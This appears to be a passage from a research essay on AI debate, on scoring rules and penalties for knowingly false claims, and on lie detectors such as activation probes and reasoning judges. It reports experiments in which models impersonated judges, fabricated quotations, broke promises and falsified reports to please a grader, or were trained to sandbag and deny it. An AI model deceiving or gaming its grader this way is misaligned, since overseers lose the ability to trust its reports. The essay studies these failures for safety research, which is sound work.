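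*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a rescaled version of the same penalty, adds that an incentive does not ensure that a model accurately estimates its chance of being right. A debater that is 95 per cent confident in a false claim will make it whichever of these thresholds applies.

### Paying for an accurate statement of confidence

A threshold reveals only whether a debater's confidence is above or below t. A proper scoring rule can reveal the confidence itself, because it pays a speaker the most, on average, for reporting the probability it actually believes. Suppose the debater states a confidence x and pays λ(x − y)², where y is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The expected penalty is

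λ[p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²] = λ(x − p)² + λp(1 − p).

The debater cannot change the second term, but it can make the first term zero by reporting its actual belief, x = p. Honest reporting is therefore its best choice even if no one can detect lies. With λ = 1 and a belief of 75 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.1875 for the honest report and 0.25 for a report of either 50 or 100 per cent. A debater that is sure a claim is false does best to report zero.

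As Moon notes, the threshold penalty is a building block of proper scoring rules. If we offered the debater the bet from Kalai and colleagues at every threshold from 0 to 1, it would accept the bets at thresholds below its confidence in the claim and refuse those above, so the threshold where it switched would reveal how confident it was.

This works only if the debater cares about nothing except the score, and a debater also wants to win. Let b be the value of the votes it gains for each unit of stated confidence. Its expected payoff is then

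bx − λ(x − p)² − λp(1 − p).

The payoff is highest where b − 2λ(x − p) = 0, so the debater reports

x = p + b/(2λ),

up to a maximum of 1. With λ = 1 and b = 0.2, it overstates its confidence by ten percentage points and presents a 75 per cent belief as 85 per cent. With b = 0.5, it claims certainty. If the judge learns the truth about only a share q of claims, the exaggeration grows to b/(2qλ), so checking half the claims doubles it.

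A judge who knew b and λ could subtract the exaggeration, except when the debater reported 100 per cent. Increasing λ shrinks the exaggeration but raises the unavoidable expected penalty on uncertain claims, λp(1 − p), which gives the debater more reason to stay silent. A credit of λ/4 for each claim would offset that penalty, because a report of 50 per cent would then score zero. But the debater could gain nearly the full credit by stating any obvious truth, so the rules would also have to limit the number of claims.

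### True claims that go unsaid

In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court rejected strict liability for criticism of public officials, largely because it would silence true statements. The case arose from an advertisement about the treatment of civil rights protesters in Montgomery, Alabama. The advertisement contained several errors, such as saying that the police had arrested Martin Luther King seven times when the true number was four. The city commissioner who supervised the police sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000. Under Alabama law, the newspaper's main defence was to prove that the advertisement was true in every detail.

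The Court overturned the award. It reasoned that critics who must guarantee every fact will hold back true statements because they doubt they can prove them in court or fear the expense. It required public officials to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The newspaper had articles in its files that contradicted parts of the advertisement, but the Court considered the failure to check them negligence at most.

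*Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974) concerned a magazine that falsely called a Chicago lawyer a communist. The Court allowed states to require less fault when the victim is a private individual than when he is a public official, but not to impose liability without fault. It saw no value in false statements of fact, but thought the law had to "protect some falsehood in order to protect speech that matters". It gave private individuals more protection partly because officials can more easily get their replies heard. A debater's opponent always has a chance to reply, which is a reason to tolerate more error in a debate.

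AI debaters have no free-speech rights or legal bills, so only the argument about lost information applies to them. That argument is weaker if the opponent has to prove that a claim is false, because a true claim that nobody can prove then draws no penalty. But judges sometimes rule true claims false. With a penalty of 10 and a gain of 1, a 10 per cent chance of that mistake would cancel the benefit of making a true claim, even for a debater that is certain of it. The opponent also will not supply what the debater leaves out, since evidence for approving the drug does not help the side arguing against approval.

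The main reply is that a debater can hedge, as the original debate proposal allows. Debater A could say it is 75 per cent confident or limit its claim to the pages it read. Either statement would give the official most of the useful information and a warning about its reliability. A strict rule would then discourage only overstatement.

Hedges have to be precise for this to work. Nobody can easily prove that "liver failure seems unlikely" is false, so a debater could avoid every penalty by being vague. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring does not handle phrases such as "I would guess". A rule can score a stated percentage, and a record of the files A opened can confirm which pages it read. Hedging also loses votes if the judge prefers confident speakers, so the judge needs to learn to discount unsupported confidence.

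### Care and the number of claims

Steven Shavell's economics paper *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) found that strict liability and negligence can both lead drivers to take proper care when only their behaviour affects the risk of accidents. But under negligence, a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and so drives too much. Under strict liability, the driver pays for those accidents and takes them into account when deciding whether to drive.

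For a debater, care means checking a claim and activity means the number of claims it makes. Suppose checking a claim subtracts 0.2 from what the debater earns and reduces the chance that the claim is false from 50 to 30 per cent. With the earlier figures, the expected penalty for a checked claim under strict liability is 1.5. The debater would earn 1 − 0.2 − 1.5 = −0.7, so it stays silent. Under a negligence rule that accepts this check as sufficient, it would earn 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so it makes the claim despite the 30 per cent chance that it is false.

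The better result depends on what the claim is worth to other people. Shavell's analysis assumes that the person who creates the risk also receives the benefits of the activity, but a debater receives only votes. Evidence of a serious danger may be worth far more to patients than to the debater, in which case strict liability will suppress too much of it. A claim that merely impresses the judge may be worth less to others than the votes it wins, so less is lost if the debater leaves it out. Shavell also found that when victims can reduce the risk too, no liability rule gives both sides the right incentives for both care and activity. In a debate, the official who relies on the claim can reduce the harm by checking it.

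### Is losing the debate penalty enough?

A separate deduction is unnecessary if fear of losing already deters falsehood. Let w be a debater's chance of winning if it stays silent, and w + a its chance if it makes the claim and the opponent does not expose it. If the opponent exposes the claim as false, the debater loses automatically. It improves its chances by speaking only if

p > 1 − a/(q(w + a)).

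If a = 0.1 and q = 0.5, a debater with a 90 per cent chance of winning needs to be 80 per cent confident in a claim before making it, as in the first example. If its chance of winning is only 10 per cent, making a claim it knows is false leaves that chance unchanged, and below 10 per cent, lying improves it. Automatic defeat therefore has the least effect on a debater that is already losing, for instance because it has to defend a wrong answer. Letting debaters choose their answers reduces this problem, and so does a separate deduction from the reward.

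The threat of defeat also depends on judges preferring the right side. Several experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge 121 claims argued by GPT-4o. Each protocol had 448 sessions. Judges were ten percentage points more accurate overall with debate than with consultancy, but the advantage among sceptics was smaller and not statistically significant.

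The judges also stated their confidence, which the researchers scored using the Brier score, a squared-error measure where lower is better. The judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50 per cent confidence would score 0.25 without giving any information. The judges' stated confidence was only slightly better than that after debate, and worse after consultancy.

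In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. They collected 507 human judgments and chose participants so that about half began with a mistaken view of the general topic. Debate raised human accuracy, while consultancy did not. Results for AI judges varied by model.

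| Experiment and judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 41.3% to 57.6% | 51.3% to 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 84.9% to 90.4% | |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% to 79.0% | |

Even after debate, people chose the wrong side in about 30 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 42 per cent in the second. At those error rates, losing the debate is an unreliable penalty for arguing something false. Neither experiment trained its debaters or compared penalty rules, so the results measure how well judges decide and don't show how debaters respond to incentives.

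Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic helps an AI judge under two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to verify the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony.

Kenton and colleagues tested the effect of rewarding a debater for winning. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30 per cent through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions included remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and 77.3 per cent when training used the correct answers directly. The critic's larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak,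 whereas without a critic it declined as training continued.

The reward for winning could also override instructions to mislead. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it gradually learned during training to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. In this setting, it was apparently easier to win by solving the problem than by deceiving the judge.

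Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, it learned to stop conceding, because it earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. With a judge that could not reason at length, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. The judge rarely caught these lies, so q was low and lying increased the critic's reward. Letting the solver reply improved the verdicts, but the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

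Kenton and colleagues report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) also raised accuracy while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems before training, and Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting the length of its reasoning.

Losing the debate is therefore a sufficient penalty only where the judge reliably notices false claims. A separate deduction would be most useful for false claims that the judge misses but software can catch. For example, a program could search the solution for each passage the critic claims to quote from it and deduct reward for any that do not appear, without having to decide whether the critic was lying.

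### Learning to please the grader

Even a penalty that works in training may teach a debater to avoid getting caught rather than to be honest. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied a related problem in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scored its work, rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse.

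Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports, the gap between the two conditions was also much larger for the late version than for the early one.

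The researchers acknowledge that the invented documents may have made honesty more prominent in both copies, so the difference between the copies is more informative than either rate alone. That difference suggests that more training made the model's honesty depend more on what it thought the grader wanted. The 9 per cent figure is encouraging for penalties, because the same model mostly kept its word when it expected a reward for doing so. But in the drug-trial debate, a debater that had learned only to satisfy its grader might report every case in the appendix that B could find and lie about any result B couldn't check.

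## Penalising only claims the debater believes false

The knowing-falsehood rule does not penalise honest mistakes, so a debater need not keep quiet when it is unsure. A debater that is only 60 per cent sure that the drug reacts badly with a common painkiller can warn the official, who can then ask for a test.

The rule also focuses penalties on the falsehoods that best predict what a debater will do next, since a debater that hid the case of liver failure to win has a reason to hide other bad news. Cooney and colleagues add that the most dangerous misaligned models may have to be aware of their own goals, because they would need to coordinate to pursue a plan across many separate conversations without getting caught. They also give the opposing view that developers ultimately want to prevent harm, whatever the model believes, and that training could probably produce a model with bad goals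 it isn't aware of. Such a model could deny having those goals without breaking this rule.

### Where a safety argument needs honesty

Buhl and colleagues sketch how a developer could use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. In their example, an agent does AI research for a company in a datacentre with no outside connection, and it might sabotage the work, for instance by faking results. The developer has to show that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that an agent that plays well is rarely wrong, that continued training keeps its error rate low after release, and that errors this rare cannot cause a disaster.

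Buhl and colleagues use "honesty" to mean giving correct answers, so their argument is mostly about accuracy. The difference between lies and mistakes matters for the errors that remain. An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time could save its errors for cases the judge cannot check and use them together to carry out a plan. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error does as much harm as possible, and ask the developer to show that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent could get away with.

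Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, one in 100 is wrong on average, and sabotage requires 20 bad actions. If errors occur at random, the chance of 20 or more in one run is about 0.3 per cent, and even then they would be unlikely to serve a common purpose. An agent that chose its errors could make none in one run and 20 in the next, with the same average accuracy. Good evidence that the agent doesn't knowingly make false claims would let the developer relax the worst-case assumption and tolerate more errors. The errors might still cluster, since one mistaken belief can spoil many experiments, but the agent wouldn't be deliberately choosing when to make them.

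The developer needs this evidence most where a single error could be disastrous, because retraining afterwards would come too late. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that aiming only for honesty might remove the need for stable arguments, which prover-estimator debate depends on, but they leave the details to future work. This is attractive because a debater could still give its sincere view of an argument with 100 essential steps, whereas prover-estimator debate may return no answer.

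### What counts as a debater's belief

To apply the rule, someone has to establish what the debater believes. One approach is to ask A several times, outside the debate and in different words, whether any treated patient had liver failure. If A always says there were no cases, it has a stable view. A debater that never opened the appendix and is guessing might contradict itself, but one that read the entry and means to hide it could answer as consistently as a sincere debater.

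Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, treat consistency as part of what makes something a belief, but not enough on its own to identify one. A model that tracked what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to verify online, would also give consistent answers. Likewise, Debater A might be reporting what drug trials usually find without having a belief about this trial.

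Evans and colleagues put more weight on behaviour. They expect a good method to attribute beliefs that predict what a system does when it acts competently, and that correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. For example, we could ask A to list the patients who need follow-up care. If A includes the patient from the appendix, it presumably knew about the liver failure, whatever it told the official.

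Cooney and colleagues trained a model to assume that the user is a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. If the user asks, the model says it has no such information, but it reveals its assumption by choosing the feminine form when it translates "I was very pleased" into French.

It is hard to find a task on which a lying debater would act on what it really believes. Economists can test people's beliefs with bets, because people want the money. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not want them. Training reward could replace the money, but it would also change the model whose beliefs we want to measure. Herrmann and Levinstein thought models' behaviour too limited to reveal stable beliefs, though an agent that searches files and runs code gives observers more behaviour to study.

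They therefore recommend looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false. A probe, a small separate model, can estimate from the debater's internal activations how it has marked a sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for calling such a state a belief, and a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

| Requirement | Meaning | Example for the drug trial |
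|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right on settled facts the model should know | The probe works on basic facts about the liver |
| Coherence | The readings agree across rewordings and logical combinations | "No patient had liver failure" and "at least one did" get opposite readings |
| Uniformity | The same method works across subjects | A probe trained on facts about cities also works on medical records |
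| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | Reversing the state changes which patients A lists for follow-up |

The liver-failure claim is difficult for a probe to assess because it is a negative sentence. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that were over 80 per cent accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, about as accurate as guessing. They also cite evidence that models may represent truth differently in positive and negative sentences about the same subject. A regulator would need to test a probe on both forms before relying on its result for A's claim.

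Researchers can check a probe's accuracy only on questions with settled answers. They can't check it on whether the drug is safe enough to approve, or on Herrmann and Levinstein's example of whether most people benefit from multivitamins. Whether an appendix records a case of liver failure is a more suitable question. It is harder to test whether A uses the belief the probe detects, because accurate beliefs help a deceiver as well as a truthful speaker. If researchers reverse the internal state that the probe reads, what A says should change, but they can't predict how without knowing what A is trying to do.

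All three approaches should detect disbelief if A read the entry, understood it and cannot disguise its behaviour. If A never opened the appendix, it may have only a rough estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. The rule then needs a threshold, such as counting a claim as disbelieved when A thinks it less than 50 per cent likely. It also needs a method that measures A's estimate precisely enough to apply that threshold.

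Testing any of these methods is also circular. Cooney and colleagues note that researchers need examples in which a model definitely believes the opposite of what it says, but establishing that it does is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method can already expose, and even on those, current detectors are too unreliable to support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

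### Do debaters argue better for what they believe?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used the consistency of a model's answers to measure its beliefs before a debate. They began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any that at least one model answered inconsistently.

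This left 145 questions. One inconsistent model was enough to remove a question, so individual models may have had stable views on many of the removed ones. Even so, if a penalty rule relied on this measure, there would often be no clear belief to compare with the debater's claim. Carro and colleagues themselves call the method relatively weak.

The models then debated each other, with three turns each and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for the side they believed. The study measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time. It shows the gaps between the two sides only in charts and does not test their statistical significance. When the debaters spoke in turn, the gap was fairly small for o3 and Gemini but much larger for GPT-4o. For comparison, when they spoke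 simultaneously, o3, the strongest debater overall, led Gemini, the weakest, by 199 points.

Carro and colleagues think this supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a model arguing for what it believed may also have been arguing for what the judge already believed. The judge chose the same side in about 85 per cent of debates on a given question, whichever models were arguing, and the debaters often had the same priorities, such as putting the law before a promise. The researchers did not measure the judge's own beliefs, so they could not rule out this explanation.

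By contrast, the quality ratings tended to favour the argument against the model's belief on relevance, clarity and evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). GPT-5 made these ratings by comparing arguments that the same model had made for opposite sides of a question, without being told which side the model believed. The paper again shows the size of these preferences only in charts. It gives exact shares for a fourth comparison, in which GPT-5 picked the less aggressive argument, choosing the disbelieved side 46.4 per cent of the time and the believed side 53.6 per cent (p = 0.0027).

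Drawing on research on people, Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, but they doubt how far this applies to AI. In any case, a judge should not treat a clear, well-supported argument as a sign that the debater believes it.

### When the debater did not choose its side

Many debate experiments assign each debater an answer, and Carro and colleagues' prompts also forbade debaters to concede. A debater that must argue for a drug it thinks is dangerous might then be penalised for following its instructions. It could learn from training to disobey, or to argue so weakly that the judge learns little from the debate.

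Courts avoid this problem because everyone knows that lawyers speak for their clients. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, lawyers do not have to vouch for the evidence they present, and at trial they may not give a personal opinion on whether their client's cause is just. A defence lawyer can argue that the evidence is too weak to convict someone the lawyer thinks is guilty. But the duty of candour forbids lawyers to make statements of fact they know are false.

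If debaters chose their own sides, they could no longer excuse a false claim by saying they were assigned to defend it, but to win, they might still choose an answer they disbelieve. Carro and colleagues told models about a judge who was likely to disagree with them, then asked which side they wanted to defend. The models often abandoned their own view for the judge's, but did so much less often when they had no description of the judge.

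Free choice is also a problem when both debaters would choose the same answer, because someone has to oppose it or nobody will look for errors. In the experiments where the debaters took turns, the model that chose first got its preferred side and its opponent had to take the other. The opponent would still need protection from a penalty for arguing that side.

A better fix is to apply the rule only to statements of fact and exempt the assigned position. Much like a lawyer, A could argue freely that the regulator should approve the drug, but it could not say that no treated patient had liver failure if it believed that one had.

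The distinction doesn't work if the assigned position is itself a statement of fact. Suppose the debate is about whether any patient had liver failure, and A has to answer "no". If A believes that answer is false, exempting it from the penalty would let A lie. A could instead tell the judge that "no" is its assigned answer and argue only that B's evidence is inconclusive, if it thinks so. If A knows the evidence is conclusive, it will have little to say and should lose.

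Exempting the assigned position also makes the obfuscated arguments problem worse. In the prime-number example, A believes its main claim is false but thinks each of its ten supporting claims is probably true. If the main claim is exempt, A has made no claim that can be penalised.

The judge could treat the ten claims as one statement, which A knows is false. But this could also penalise a careful debater that makes 100 independent claims, each 99 per cent likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is only 37 per cent, so under a 50 per cent threshold the debater would count as disbelieving its own case. Lowering the threshold to, say, 5 per cent would spare this debater and still catch A, which knows that its ten claims can't all be true. But even the lower threshold would catch honest debaters whose arguments contained thousands of such claims.

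Assigning a debater a side could also change what it believes. Cooney and colleagues warn that instructing a model to play a role may lead it to sincerely adopt a false belief, in which case it is no longer lying.

### Coming to believe the falsehood

A debater can avoid knowing falsehoods by telling the truth or by believing its own false claims. Evans and colleagues call the second "strategic delusion". Suppose a debater's reward is its share of the votes, which is 75 per cent for a convincing falsehood and 50 per cent for the truth, minus 0.5 if it knowingly tells a falsehood. If every lie is detected, the truthful debater earns 0.5 and the liar 0.25, but a debater that believes the falsehood earns 0.75. Training would favour the deluded debater even if nobody intended it to.

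Evans and colleagues also worried that developers might deliberately delude a system, especially if they could change its beliefs on demand. The system could then sincerely mislead customers but keep accurate beliefs for its other work. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, have taken a step towards changing beliefs on demand, although their aim was to create better tests of AI safety. They generated about 10,000 false facts and wrote documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took each fact for granted. They then trained small models on the documents, with the relevant fact in a marked section of the prompt.

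The researchers tested the models on false facts that were not in the training data. On simple questions, the original model treated the false fact as its own knowledge in 9 per cent of responses, compared with 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. In one example, the trained model invented authorities to support the falsehood and dismissed the truth as outdated.

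Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside the model for traces of words such as "false" and "wrong". These were common when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained model they were no more common for false facts than for true ones. A company that wanted its drug approved might therefore put the false claim "no treated patient had liver failure" in the marked section, and a lie detector might not flag it when the debater repeated it.

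The technique has limits that would matter in a debate. The model held the belief less firmly when a user challenged it, as an opponent would. The belief was also weaker for events after the model's original training data ended, because the model often mentioned that the information came from the prompt. A new drug trial would be one of these events.

Training a separate model on each falsehood made the beliefs more resistant to challenge. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that the training documents for this method do not need to look realistic or seem to come from credible sources. It matters more that they state the falsehood directly and agree with one another.

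If a developer deliberately deluded the debater, the rule could count the developer's knowledge as the debater's. That would not help if training had produced the delusion by accident, because then perhaps nobody would know that the claim was false.

### Avoiding the evidence

A debater can also avoid learning that a claim is false by not checking it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011) is the leading American case on such wilful blindness. SEB held a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought one of the fryers in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything but its appearance. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer found no problem, and Pentalpha began supplying its fryer to an American company.

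SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew its customers would infringe a patent. Eight of the nine justices held that deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one thinks highly probable counts as knowledge, but that ignoring a known risk does not. Pentalpha's president held US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack US patent markings. The Court could see no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

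Justice Kennedy dissented because he thought wilful blindness was a different state of mind from knowledge. Someone can see a high probability that a claim is true and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying is always as blameworthy as one who knowingly helps the client lie. He thought the doctrine was often unnecessary, because a jury can treat avoiding the evidence as a sign of actual knowledge.

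An AI debater could do what Pentalpha did by using a helper. Suppose debater A suspects that the appendix records a case of liver failure, gives another model only the main text to search, and repeats that model's report that there was no liver failure. If A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the appendix records a case, it gives its own claim only a 20 per cent chance of being true. A rule that penalises claims the debater thinks are more than 50 per cent likely to be false would already cover this. The doctrine adds something only if the rule requires the debater to be nearly certain that the claim is false.

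It would not cover a debater that had never formed a suspicion. If A tended to lose debates after opening safety appendices, training could teach it to open fewer of them. A would then miss the evidence out of habit, without thinking bad news was likely or deciding to avoid it. Penalising that habit requires a negligence standard, based on what A should have checked.

### When another part of the system knows

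Evans and colleagues describe a company spokesperson who says something she believes but her colleagues know to be false. We might say that the company has lied even though she has not. An AI debater made up of several models could lie in the same way. One model reads the trial report and notes the liver failure, another leaves it out when summarising the notes, and a third tells the official that there were no cases of it. A lie detector that examined only the third model would classify the false claim as a sincere mistake.

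The rule could treat the whole system as knowing anything that one part has recorded. Developers would then gain nothing by keeping the speaking model ignorant. But a false claim caused by a careless summary would count as a lie, so the rule would no longer spare many honest errors. To spare them, the judge would have to find out whether the summarising model left the case out by accident or to help win the debate.

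A single model may also use a fact in one context and fail to recall it in another. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where it makes the statement. Some other researchers count it as a lie if the model holds the contrary belief in any context. If A remembers the liver failure when it lists patients for follow-up care but not when it argues for approval, it has lied only on the broader definition.

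## Reading a model's beliefs and training on the result

A rule against knowing falsehoods needs a lie detector, a method for estimating whether a model disbelieves what it says. Today's detectors work fairly well on models told to lie, but much less well on models trained to hide something. Once a detector affects a debater's reward, training can also favour lies that the detector misses.

### Four kinds of lie detector

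Suppose debater A tells the official that no treated patient had liver failure. Cooney and colleagues tested four ways to find out whether a model in this position believes its own statement.

An activation probe uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it produces each word. Researchers record these while the model states simple facts, sometimes with instructions to be honest and sometimes with instructions to deceive. They train a small classifier to tell the two conditions apart, then apply it to A's statement and average its scores across the words. This test used the Apollo probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025.

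With a follow-up probe, A is asked whether it lied in its last message, and a classifier reads its activations as it answers yes or no. The classifier's training examples include both models that lied and then confessed and models that lied and then denied it, so it can flag A even if A says no.

An answer-probability method tests A with 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the drug trial. For each question, the method compares the probabilities A gives to "yes" and "no". A classifier then checks these comparisons for the pattern that tends to follow a lie.

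A reasoning judge is another model that reads the reasoning A writes before answering. If A wrote that it should avoid mentioning the patient in the appendix, that would be strong evidence of a lie. In this test the judge was GPT-5.5 Pro, which rated, from 0 to 10, its confidence that the model had lied. A rating of 8 or more counted as a flag.

Whoever runs the debate may not have the access these methods need. Both probes require the model's activations, which only its developer can record unless the weights are public. The answer-probability method requires the probabilities the model assigns to its words, and the reasoning judge requires the unedited reasoning. Every method except the reasoning judge also needs new training examples from each model it examines.

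In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what each level of access adds. They trained detectors on true-or-false answers that four open models gave, sometimes under instruction to deceive. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

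Detectors given only the text of the reply scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. Adding activations from the layer nearest the output raised scores by 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, 100 examples gave a score of 0.92, compared with 0.90 from 3,000 examples without it. A regulator might therefore ask a developer for one layer's activations instead of the whole model, at least to catch lies of a kind it has already seen.

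### Lying on request and lying by training

Cooney and colleagues first told 31 open models, with between two billion and a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia. They used only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which suggests it knew the answer. Sixty-four prompts encouraged lying, for example through pressure or role-play, and 64 encouraged honesty. Half the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if anyone challenged it.

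All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The reasoning judge did best, with a balanced accuracy above 0.9 for most of them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest statements it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The judge scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 and three older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning before answering.

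A debater that learned to lie in training might be harder to catch than one following an instruction. The researchers therefore trained 13 models, from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, to hide one of seven behaviours. These include making up academic citations about AI safety and deliberately getting mathematics questions wrong when they are in English. Each model mentions its behaviour in its reasoning but denies it when a user asks. The detectors had to distinguish these denials from honest answers about behaviours the model did not have.

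| Detector | Access needed | Balanced accuracy on prompted lies | Balanced accuracy on trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe (Apollo) | Activations | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up probe | Activations and a further question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answer probabilities | Probabilities and 50 further questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Reasoning judge | Written reasoning | Above 0.9 for most models | 0.82 |

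The figures for the first three detectors are medians. To find out why they fell, the researchers took a Qwen model that had not been trained to lie and prompted it to hide what it knew about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the answer-probability method still did no better than guessing, so they apparently cannot detect this kind of lie however it arises. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training the model to lie weakened the probe.

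The Apollo probe's poor result is partly due to its threshold. Its AUROC on the trained models was 0.75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. But the researchers had set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of responses to ordinary requests, and it separated these models' lies from their honest answers poorly. Choosing a better threshold would require examples of the model's lies, which a developer looking for unknown lies doesn't have.

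The researchers' selection of test cases inflates the reasoning judge's score of 0.82. They discarded any response whose reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief, so the judge only had to detect lies that were visible in the text it could read. A debater that kept the liver failure out of its reasoning would be much harder to catch. The researchers also did not train any of the models to evade a detector.

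The same study found an error in the best-known earlier result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies while flagging 1 per cent of honest responses. Their method classifies a response by its average score, but their code set the threshold using the scores of individual words. When the threshold was set using average scores instead, the detection rate on a set of role-playing tests fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

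### Proving a belief to test a detector

Testing a lie detector requires another way to know what a model believes, so Cooney and colleagues used written reasoning to establish each hidden belief, then tested detectors that could not see the reasoning. They also checked that the beliefs carried over to new situations. For example, the models that hid their ability in mathematics reasoned about underperforming on 94 per cent of new questions, including problems disguised as interview puzzles.

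This approach may still make the probes look better than they are, because a lie that appears in a model's reasoning may also leave clearer traces in its activations. The researchers say nobody yet knows how much difference this makes. A capable model might also recognise the test and lie more detectably there than it would in use.

A more basic problem with earlier tests is that many of the models in them may not have been lying. The same researchers surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Many were versions of Llama 3.3, which is unreliable when asked about itself. Even before any such training, when asked about four hidden behaviours it did not have, it confessed to them in 17.5 to 20 per cent of its answers, compared with at most 2.5 per cent for the Qwen models.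 If a model believes what it says, a detector that classifies it as honest is right, but the test counts that as a miss.

In a debate, researchers can establish what a debater believes more easily by controlling what it reads. They could put the appendix page in A's prompt and check whether a detector flags A's claim that no patient had liver failure. They can reasonably assume that a capable model believes a plausible fact in its prompt, though less so for an implausible one. These test cases would be much closer to real debates than trivia questions are, but they would not cover a debater that found the page itself and understood it in some unexpected way.

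### Lies the detector has not seen

A detector trained on one kind of lie often fails on another. With full access and all the training data, Goyal and colleagues' detectors scored an average AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of the lies they had trained on, but 0.67 on other kinds. These other kinds included a model falsely denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question and deliberately choosing a wrong answer to one. More training data often made detection of other kinds of lie worse, probably because the detectors learned details specific to the original lies.

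Some of that failure may come from the test. On the deliberate wrong answers, the detector for Llama scored 0.49, about the same as guessing. But when Cooney and colleagues checked that model's data, an automated reviewer disagreed with 34 per cent of the labels on supposed lies. No detector could do well if a third of those labels were wrong. Mislabelling does not explain the weak results in the other settings, however.

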